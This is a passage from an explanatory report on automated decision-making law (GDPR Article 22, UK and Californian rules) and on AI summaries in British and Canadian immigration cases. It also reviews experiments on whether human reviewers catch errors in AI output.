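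If Article 22 did apply, the agency would probably need a law authorising the practice, since a fellowship may involve no contract and an applicant who depends on the agency can hardly consent freely. The agency would also have to give her an explanation. It could produce one by changing a single fact in her file, such as a two-year career break, and running the model many times on each version, because the output varies. If the model recommended refusal in 90 runs out of 100 with the break and 40 out of 100 without it, she would have good reason to think the break counted against her. This is better evidence of what the agency "actually applied" than a reason the model writes when asked, though it shows the model's general tendency and cannot explain a particular memo.

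### What counts as human involvement

An organisation that wants to stay outside these rules usually says that a person took part in the decision. EU, British and Californian law each treat that claim differently.

| Law | Human involvement that counts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | The article has no definition. Regulators' guidelines from 2018 ask for more than a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision who considers all the relevant data | In force since May 2018; amendment under negotiation |
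| Britain: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision, judged partly by how far profiling produced it | Became law in June 2025; these provisions in force since February 2026 |
| California: privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology | A person who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | In effect since January 2026; businesses must comply with these duties from 1 January 2027 |

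The European Commission proposed the EU amendment in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. In a position paper, the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026) also saw a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seem to have resisted. Their delegations received the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the change to Article 22 appeared to have been removed.

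EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes the position's GDPR changes and mentions none to Article 22. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will start only once Parliament has its own position. Until the two sides agree, Article 22 applies as the court interpreted it in 2023.

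Britain has already relaxed its version. The 2025 Act keeps a general ban, with exceptions, on significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. It allows most others if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act also lets a minister specify by regulation which kinds of case have or lack meaningful human involvement, so the definition could change without a new Act. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but need not follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU. British law therefore leaves open whether a credit agency's score can itself be a decision.

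California's regulations contain the most detailed test but apply to the fewest organisations. They cover businesses above certain thresholds that make significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and lending, but not government agencies. Federal credit reporting law governs much of what credit bureaus do, so the regulations might do little for a Californian in OQ's position. An earlier draft would have covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision, which is fairly close to the European court's "draws strongly". The California Privacy Protection Agency dropped that wording in 2025, and the final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

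A recruiter who reads only a generated memo on each candidate before rejecting them fails California's test, because she has not reviewed the other relevant information. European regulators would probably call her review a token gesture. A colleague who skims each application, understands the software and is free to disagree with it could pass in California even if he follows the memo 97 times in 100, because the test does not include how often he departs from it. His employer would be less safe under the SCHUFA reasoning, because a court could treat the memo as the decision and ask how much his reading ever changed the outcome.

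## AI summaries and refusal letters in British and Canadian immigration cases

The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, gives its caseworkers AI-generated summaries to read alongside the file. Canada's immigration department disclosed in 2026 that it had used generative AI while processing an application it then refused. Both governments say that a person decides every refusal.

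### The Home Office's two tools

The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) condenses the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to fifty pages or more, into a short document. Another Home Office tool, Asylum Policy Search (APS), is a chat assistant that answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising the relevant parts of the department's country policy notes, which officials use to judge how dangerous it would be to send someone back. A caseworker might ask whether the police in a particular country protect women from violent husbands.

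Both tools run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. The Home Office gave all asylum decision-makers APS from July 2025 and ACS from April 2026. In December 2025, the Home Office minister Alex Norris told Parliament that the department was also working on an assistant for writing asylum letters (Norris (2025), in *Asylum*).

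Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), written by lawyers and quoted by the immigration law site EIN, says these tools "create new text" for caseworkers to consider. The model therefore determines what is kept from an interview and how it is phrased, whereas a conventional search engine would have taken caseworkers to the original wording.

### What the pilot measured

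The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who had an AI tool with colleagues who did not. Participants logged their own cases. The Home Office chose offices that were available to take part, so those offices may not be typical.

| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Country policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Trial dates | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
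| Caseworkers with and without the tool | 60 and 15, then 45 and 15 | 50 and 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |

Caseworkers with ACS spent 23 minutes less reviewing a transcript than those without it, a 32 per cent reduction, which implies that review time fell from about 72 minutes to 49. With APS, caseworkers saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when writing the decision.

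Technical specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker saw it. They withdrew 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. Assessors examined a sample of decisions from both groups and upheld a similar proportion in each. The Home Office concluded that ACS had neither improved nor damaged the quality of decisions.

That conclusion applies to a process in which a specialist reads each summary first. Caseworkers in the trial never received the summaries that specialists had judged faulty, so the comparison is little evidence of what would happen if they did. The evaluation also does not state how many decisions the assessors sampled, and a small sample could easily miss an occasional serious error.

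Even after this screening, 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries. If that figure comes from the 26 usable survey replies, it represents six people. Most respondents (77 per cent) said a summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information.

The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple. Caseworkers who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source, and some said they saved very little time as a result. APS did supply references, and 79 per cent of its 39 respondents were confident that it represented the policy notes accurately, while two were not.

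The Home Office also asked caseworkers in interviews whether the summaries had influenced their decisions, and none thought they had. This is weak evidence, because people may not notice that they have absorbed a summary's emphasis. Experiments that plant errors and count how many a reviewer catches are a better test.

### Fewer checks after the rollout

In April 2026 an MP asked what the Home Office was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers. In *Asylum*, a written answer dated 28 April, Norris (2026) replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. He added that quality checks on decisions cover whether the official considered every document, and that the Home Office was setting up the same kind of evaluation and error reporting for ACS as it had for APS. He did not describe any check on a summary before a caseworker reads it.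 He used the same text to answer a separate question about how the Home Office was monitoring both tools.

The government's best defence is that caseworkers must read everything. If a caseworker reads all fifty pages with care, an omission from the summary does little harm. The time saving is consistent with this rule, since several caseworkers described the summary as a refresher, and someone who has read a transcript may need only a reminder before writing the decision. But the evaluation reports no measurement of whether caseworkers with a summary still read the full transcript. The pressure to skip it is greatest when caseworkers are short of time, and that shortage is why the Home Office wanted the tool.

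Open Rights Group spent six months investigating how the tools worked in practice, using six responses to freedom of information requests and ministers' replies to questions from two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer. It found that Home Office experts had checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. The live summaries sampled also had a higher error rate than those in the pilot, though the group's published findings do not include the rate.

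If the rate had stayed at the pilot's 9 per cent, about 90 of every 1,000 summaries would be faulty, and experts would look at only three of the 1,000. A sample like that can help the Home Office estimate how often the tool fails, but almost every faulty summary would still reach a caseworker. In the pilot, specialists had removed the faulty summaries they found.

Open Rights Group also reports that ACS summaries receive no quality assurance. This seems to conflict with the expert checks, unless it means that nobody routinely reviews a summary before use. According to the group, the Home Office has no plans for an independent audit and has not entered either tool in the government's public register of algorithms. The group wants ministers to suspend both tools.

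The group is campaigning for a ban, so it has a reason to stress failures, but its main findings are difficult to dismiss because they come from the government's own replies. The higher error rate calls for more caution, because the experts may have applied a stricter standard than the pilot's specialists did, or picked out difficult cases. Nobody outside the Home Office can tell without the numbers. The figures also don't show how many faulty summaries led to a wrong decision.

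The Home Office does not tell claimants that a tool has summarised their interview. Norris (2026) explained in *Asylum*, an answer from the day before, that the department does not give claimants details of its process or tools and that the arrival of AI had not changed this. There is some reason to withhold a caseworker's private notes, but an AI summary differs from them because a caseworker who writes notes has read the interview and is more likely to notice an error that conflicts with what she remembers. Claimants are unlikely to ask for a summary if they do not know it exists. The lawyers commissioned by Open Rights Group thought it might breach British data protection law to give people no opportunity to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data.

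### The missing note on Morocco

In July 2026 a British judge suggested that AI might explain a false reference in a refusal letter. The case concerned a Moroccan woman who had sought asylum with her child. She described a forced marriage as a minor, rape and severe violence, and feared that her husband would kill her. The Home Office refused the claim. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use*, the letter cited a July 2021 country policy note as evidence that Morocco offered enough protection to women in her circumstances.

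The first judge to hear her appeal also relied on the note when dismissing the appeal. In the Upper Tribunal, nobody could find the note. Betty de G. (2026), drawing on a report in the *Guardian*, writes in *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* that the judge there concluded that such a note seemed never to have existed. The Home Office's specialist unit could not confirm that it had. The Home Office eventually produced a different, internal note that the tribunal had never received, and that note did not conclude that Morocco was safe for a woman in her situation.

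The judge thought the letter had features consistent with the use of AI but stressed that nobody had proved this. An official might have cited a real internal note under the wrong name, although that note would not have supported the refusal either. The judge did not need to settle the cause to find a procedural irregularity, because relying on a document that did not exist was comparable to relying on false evidence. The woman's asylum case continues.

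The false reference was in the Home Office's letter, where she and the first judge could both read it, but it still went uncorrected through an appeal. She could have corrected a mistake about her own marriage, but she had little reason to know which notes the Home Office had published about Morocco.

### Kémy Adé's job duties

Kémy Adé has a doctorate in the immunology of ageing from Sorbonne University and was a postdoctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada. In February 2026, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, refused her permanent residence on the grounds that her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. The immigration lawyer Powell (2026) explains in *When AI gets it wrong* that the letter listed duties such as wiring control circuits and building robot panels as hers. Adé had never done this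 work or claimed to.

The *Toronto Star* first reported the case in March. *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a post by haroldbasset on the technology site Slashdot, quotes the newspaper's account of a disclaimer in the letter. According to the disclaimer, IRCC had used generative AI to support processing of the application, an officer had verified all the generated content, and the AI had neither made nor recommended the decision. The newspaper believed this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in an immigration refusal.

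Adé's lawyer could not understand how a human had made the decision and wanted to see what the officer had seen. IRCC insisted that a human officer had decided the case and that generative AI was not used in the final decision. Powell reported in April that the department had reopened the file after the lawyer asked it to reconsider. Adé would get another review but did not yet have permanent residence.

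IRCC refused Adé because of her supposed duties, so whoever or whatever wrote the description of those duties supplied the reason for the refusal. The department's statement could still be accurate in a narrow sense, because an officer may have made the formal decision without any recommendation from the software. The European court's SCHUFA judgment dealt with a similar defence, that the software's output was only information for someone else's decision, although the judgment does not apply in Canada.

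The lawyer thought the software had hallucinated, or made up, the job description. That is plausible, but the duties would suit an industrial electrician, so the text might have come from another applicant's file or a standard description of an occupation. To find out, someone would need the software's input and output and a record of what the officer opened. The officer's failure is clearer, because comparing the description with any document about Adé's research should have exposed the mismatch.

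IRCC's public statements about generative AI are also hard to reconcile. Its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a briefing note for questions in Parliament, rules out using tools such as ChatGPT "in support of decision-making" on applications. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports the department's statement that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application. Yet a Canadian Press report, published by Narcity as *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog*, quotes the immigration minister's press secretary listing "generating summaries for officers" among the uses of the department's AI.

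The statements may be consistent if IRCC treats preparing a file as separate from deciding it. But an officer's decision depends on the facts presented to her, and a false summary can change those facts even if it contains no recommendation.

### How Canadian courts review a refusal

An applicant can ask the Federal Court to review a refusal. The judge considers whether the officer's decision was reasonable and the procedure fair, not whether the applicant deserves residence. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's 2019 *Vavilov* judgment. Cassandra Fultz, an immigration practitioner interviewed by New Canadian Media, says it requires decisions to be transparent, intelligible and responsive to the evidence. A refusal based on duties that appear nowhere in the application would be hard to defend on that standard, and Powell notes that the court can set such a refusal aside.

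In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), the Federal Court rejected a man's argument that IRCC's use of Chinook made its refusal of his work permit unfair or unreasonable. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, describe Chinook as a tool that helps officers review applications, organise files and prepare reasons. According to Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, the court saw its task as reviewing the legality of the decision, and the critical question was whether a human officer had exercised the power to make it.

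A year later, in *Mehrara v. Canada*, Justice Michael Battista set aside a refusal that IRCC had processed with a newer version of Chinook. The officer had not engaged with detailed evidence from the applicants. The court did not object to Chinook, but it required the officer to show that they had considered the evidence. Neither case concerned a language model, though the same reasoning could easily apply to one.

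This approach helps an applicant whose refusal is visibly bad, because she can win without proving how the software worked. Adé's strongest argument would have been that the duties were not hers, and she could have made it without knowing that IRCC had used AI. The approach helps less when the reasons look sensible but rest on an incomplete summary. The applicant then has to show that the software affected the result, and Karas points out that the information needed to do so is often unavailable.

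The Federal Court has asked more of lawyers who use generative AI. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), a lawyer relied on a legal research tool that invented court decisions, and admitted using it only after the court had asked several times. The court held that lawyers must disclose their use of generative AI and have a human verify its output, and that this lawyer's conduct justified a costs penalty. In *Haghshenas*, by contrast, the applicant had to show that the software mattered.

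Going to court is also slow and expensive. Narcity reports that immigration filings in the Federal Court rose from about 6,400 in 2020 to more than 28,000 in 2025. Some lawyers partly blame automation, saying that officers spend less time on each file and give formulaic reasons. IRCC denies that technology is responsible and cites several other causes. Filings would also rise if the department refused more people, so the increase alone doesn't show whether automation is responsible.

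### What the Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires

Canada's directive is meant to catch problems before they reach court. Before using a system, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire about the system's risks and safeguards, and publish the results. It must tell people beforehand that software will make or assist a decision, and give them a meaningful explanation afterwards. It must also test the system, monitor its results and tell people how they can challenge a decision. The directive has four impact levels, and several of these duties are stricter at the higher levels.

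The directive covers generated summaries that an officer sees while deciding, so if software produced Adé's job description, the directive probably covered that software. The disclaimer in her refusal letter came too late to be advance notice, although IRCC may have given notice elsewhere. It was also a poor explanation, because it stated that the department had used generative AI but did not identify the generated text or the documents it was based on. The directive is government policy, not a statute, so a breach would not automatically overturn a refusal.

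Published assessments can also be of little use to the people they concern. University of Toronto researchers compared IRCC's impact assessment for its visitor visa sorting system with thousands of Reddit posts, according to New Canadian Media. Applicants compared bank balances, property and waiting times to work out what had happened to them. They described delays that had disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers, while the department's assessment rated such effects as moderate and reversible at most. People who post about their visas may have had worse experiences than those who don't, but the gap still matters because the department answers the questionnaire about its own system and has fewer duties if the rating is lower.

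The directive requires a human to make the final decision at the upper two levels, but a human also made the final decision in Adé's case. The immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed told New Canadian Media that internal figures suggest officers spend under two minutes on each temporary residence application. Adé had applied for permanent residence, so the figure may not apply to her case. If it is accurate, many officers have time to read little more than a summary.

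### Who can see the mistake

Suppose an asylum seeker tells her interviewer that the police sent her away because her husband's brother is an officer. ACS shortens this to say only that she did not receive police protection, and the caseworker refuses her claim because she could have gone to the police. Her refusal letter will include that reason, and she can point to the transcript page that contradicts it.

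If she also mentioned taking part in political protests and the summary omits them, the letter may not discuss them either. Even if she notices, she cannot tell whether the caseworker dismissed the protests as unimportant or never saw them mentioned. The caseworker, like the minister in *Peko-Wallsend*, would have to look beyond the summary to discover the omission.

The error in Adé's case was unusually easy to detect because it appeared in the letter and concerned her own work. The list of duties probably helped her challenge more than the disclaimer did. But the disclaimer committed IRCC to the claim that an officer had verified the text, and anyone who knew Adé's job could see that the check had failed. A single letter cannot show how often this happens.

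Britain has disclosed more than Canada about the system but less about individual cases. The Home Office published the 9 per cent figure itself, and MPs and campaigners learned from ministers' answers how few summaries experts now check. But a claimant cannot use those figures to show that her own summary was wrong, and she has no way to test the assurance that her caseworker read everything.

The Home Office could send each claimant the summary and the interview transcript before deciding. The claimant knows what she said and is the person most likely to notice that the protests are missing. Many claimants would need a translator or a lawyer to read the summary with them, and caseworkers would have to deal with the corrections, which could easily take longer than the 23 minutes the summary saves.

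## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

The British and Canadian immigration departments rely on officials to notice software's mistakes, and many laws do the same. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 policies from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms and compared them with research on how people use such systems. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for.

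### Three kinds of oversight

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that a human must keep discretion over the outcome. Canada's directive is one of these, but ten are documents such as manuals and court rulings about American risk scores for criminal defendants and for families suspected of child neglect. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight by someone who can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information.

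Green thinks an agency can easily avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who signs everything. Discretion does not solve the problem if people are bad at judging when to use it. He is nearly as doubtful about meaningful oversight, because most officials in high-stakes settings can already overrule the software, explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces over-reliance without removing it.

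Green's second finding is that a human reviewer makes a faulty system look safe and takes the blame when it fails. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

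He finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, the risk assessment that California's prisons also use. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. If a score may never change a sentence, a court has no reason to consult it.

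Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions, which are unusually hard to review. A judge, for example, cannot look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green's conclusion might be too pessimistic for generated text, since a caseworker can compare a summary with the interview transcript.

### Institutional oversight

Green wants an agency to show in advance that a system is appropriate for a decision, which he calls institutional oversight. He does not want to abolish human review or ban algorithms.

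In the first stage, the agency must write a justification showing that the system does not violate fundamental rights, that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, and that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most of the work. If it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In cases between these two, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

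An agency that plans to use human reviewers has to test them too. Green suggests starting with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public and then repeating them with practitioners. The agency would keep monitoring its reviewers after launch.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification, and the agency cannot use the system without approval. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments can use surveillance technology only if the council consents after a public meeting. Another is the notice-and-comment procedure for American federal rules. Canada already required approval for its highest-impact systems, but that approval came from within government. Green found no policy that made agencies test human reviewers before launch.

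The second stage is more doubtful because a council that wants the savings may approve a poor system, and a supplier can replace a language model months after the vote. The first stage is easier to defend, since an agency that relies on its reviewers should know how many errors they catch.

### Trusting too much and correcting too much

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the museum's programme officer repeats an invented figure that the progress report contradicts. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system gave no warning.

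According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. The review's clearest estimate comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

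Reviewers can also err by overruling correct output. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often rejected a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, which raised detention rates. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Mistaken overrides matter more as a system improves. Suppose software gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer corrects half of the 50 mistakes but also overturns 4 per cent of the correct results. She fixes 25 cases and gets 38 others wrong, so the office makes 13 more mistakes than it would have without her.

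### Doctors with faulty advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, the same model as the Home Office's asylum tools. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the six patients.

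*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given sound ChatGPT advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice containing errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70 per cent of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

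The average probably understates the harm in the cases with errors. If both groups did equally well on the three patients with sound advice, scores on the other three must have been about 28 points lower than the comparison group's. But every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial did not measure how they would have done without it. Some of those given faulty advice may have abandoned a correct diagnosis, while others may only have missed out on help that the comparison group received.

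Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to approving a letter. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply that they could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, even though the texts were short and dealt with a familiar kind of problem. Because only four drafts were faulty, the result depends a good deal on which errors the researchers chose.

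### Benefits caseworkers and a chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) included a group that worked without AI, so they could distinguish the effect of being misled by AI from the effect of having no AI help. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people with benefits such as food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

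Of the 125 caseworkers, 31 answered without help and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had chosen these suggestions in advance, so they controlled how many were wrong.

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even poor suggestions raised the average, because the questions were hard and unaided caseworkers got only half of them right. But wrong suggestions reduced accuracy on the 35 questions where at least some participants saw one. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 38 per cent of these right. A correct suggestion raised that to 73 per cent, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 points, to roughly the level of guessing. On easy questions, where unaided caseworkers scored 75 per cent, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds,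 but this figure is uncertain because only four of the 35 questions were easy.

A tool can therefore raise average accuracy even though its users miss most of its errors. If a suggestion is right with probability *p*, a caseworker's expected accuracy on these 35 questions is

0.73*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*),

which exceeds the unaided 0.38 once *p* passes about 0.34. A chatbot that was wrong more often than right would still help on average. Easy questions are different, because a correct suggestion raised accuracy only from 75 to 85 per cent. By the same calculation, the chatbot has to be right a little over 80 per cent of the time before it helps. Nava, the company whose chatbot inspired the study, had built one that answered 85 per cent of the study's questions correctly. A client with an easy question would gain little from it on average, and could lose an answer that the caseworker would otherwise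 have got right.

The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even when every suggestion was right, they answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70 per cent of suggestions, and they did not agree noticeably more often with better chatbots. An office that saw them reject three suggestions in ten might have taken this as a sign of careful checking.

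### When people did catch the errors

Green acknowledges some evidence that human reviewers can catch machine errors. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a screening tool that predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. Screeners see the score when they decide whether to investigate a report of neglect or abuse. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that screeners who had received miscalculated scores overrode many of them.

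This evidence is valuable because the screeners were handling real families in a working office. The county also required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override, which made overriding a score harder than agreeing with it. The screeners had the report about the family as well as the score, which may be how they noticed something was wrong. They overrode many errors, but some still went through.

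Other child-welfare workers have noticed bad output. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which workers who knew a tool's limits overrode its recommendations or manipulated what they typed into it. Colorado's benefits workers similarly entered fictitious data.

Human review can also work well on text. *For the Record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Those errors may have been easier to find than errors in a fluent draft, since a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. According to the paper, omissions are harder to spot.

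Some of the older experiments probably exaggerated automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers paid by the task, who had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. But more recent experiments found it in doctors and caseworkers working on problems from their own fields, so it is hard to attribute the bias entirely to the choice of participants.

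In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had an AI checker and paid online raters judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model was accurate. The checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time and the average rater 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the checker. Sending only those sentences to people raised accuracy across the whole set to 89.3 per cent.

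This arrangement depends on how well the software's confidence predicts its accuracy. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and measured confidence by how often it reached its most common verdict. This measure proved fairly reliable, but an agency cannot get the same information from how confident a single memo sounds. Reviewers would also never see cases where the checker was confident but wrong.

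### What made the difference

Jain and colleagues tested what a reviewer ought to see by giving different groups of raters different parts of the checker's work on the uncertain sentences. Raters who saw only its search results and quotations from web pages improved from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the checker's verdict was right, and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict reached about 86 per cent when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

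An official might similarly do better with marked passages from a file than with a memo that recommends a decision. In the Home Office's pilot, caseworkers received interview summaries with neither the passages nor references to them. But quotations can also mislead if the software leaves out important ones. The raters were also checking single sentences, which is simpler than assessing an asylum claim.

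In a later round, when the raters had more practice, they scored 82.7 per cent without help, and the quotations no longer improved their results on the uncertain sentences. Showing them the reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. An agency that tests its reviewers only before launch could be using a form of help that makes them less accurate a year later.

Warnings can direct attention to doubtful cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on three other language models' ratings of the advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other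 half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The researchers tested the two measures together, so either could have produced most of the effect. The lights may also work less well in practice. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's advice themselves, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. Models trained on similar text may make some of the same mistakes on their own, and a physician would then see a green light beside wrong advice.

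Forming a view first also seems to help. Green points to experiments in which people used an algorithm's advice better after making their own preliminary decision. This takes little time when the advice is a number. But if the advice is a summary of a fifty-page transcript, the official would have to read the transcript first, and the summary would no longer save much time. An office might accept the extra reading for its most serious decisions.

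None of these experiments gave some reviewers more time than others, so they provide little evidence on whether extra time helps. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, an average of twelve and a half minutes each, and the faulty advice still lowered their scores. The caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with a chatbot and 38 without, so reading the suggestion seems to have replaced some of their own thinking or checking. Reviewers who have more time to check may not use it for that.

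To correct errors, reviewers need both the freedom to disagree and some independent way to find out that the output is wrong. Freedom alone was not enough for the physicians, who could ignore ChatGPT altogether, or for the judges who used that freedom badly in rejecting release recommendations. In Allegheny County, staff overrode wrong scores even though the rules made overrides harder.

### Offices with caseloads

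Half the cases in both trials with AI-trained physicians contained errors, as did four of the 18 drafts that Biro and colleagues used. Doctors who see that many errors may well become suspicious. If only one summary in fifty is wrong, an official may go weeks without seeing a serious error and check less carefully by the time one appears. The experiments could therefore overstate how often reviewers catch errors in practice.

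These experiments could also underestimate how well reviewers catch errors at work. Gosciak and colleagues asked caseworkers not to use Google or other outside tools, whereas at work they could check a policy manual, ask a colleague or phone the client. Some people also take more care when a mistake would hurt a real person. Nearly 37 per cent of the caseworkers failed a check on whether they were reading instructions closely. The researchers kept them in the main results because they thought the distraction resembled ordinary working conditions, but an online test may bore people more than their jobs do.

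Officials with a full caseload have less time for careful review. An official who finds a doubtful sentence has to search the file, correct the draft and perhaps explain the delay, while accepting it takes seconds. In one simulation described in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, someone with 40 drafts a day would spend three hours on editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) raises a similar problem, based on 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. If managers have already given staff more cases because they expect AI to save time, staff won't have those three hours. Laboratory experiments can impose a time limit, but they don't reproduce a backlog, targets or a supervisor asking why one person is slower than the rest.

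People may also stop using a tool over time, which avoids its errors but also loses its help. An experiment that lasts a single session can't show this. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a benefits chatbot in Los Angeles during which use tended to decline.

Researchers also need a right answer in order to count mistakes. Questions about food stamp rules have one, as do most of the invented patient cases. The question of whether a museum deserves another year of funding may not, so a reviewer can follow a memo's emphasis without making an error that an outsider could identify. Green cites simulated sentencing decisions in which risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to weigh risk more heavily relative to other considerations. An accurate memo that opens with a museum's falling attendance could shift a director's attention in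 the same way.

The experiments with caseworkers and physicians mainly tested wrong advice, which is easier to plant and score than an omission. But omissions may be the greater danger for officials who work from summaries. To measure how often caseworkers catch them, researchers would have to remove a material fact from a summary, such as an asylum seeker's account of her political protests, keep the full transcript available, and count how many caseworkers found the missing fact during a normal day's work.

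## The humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT's reasons

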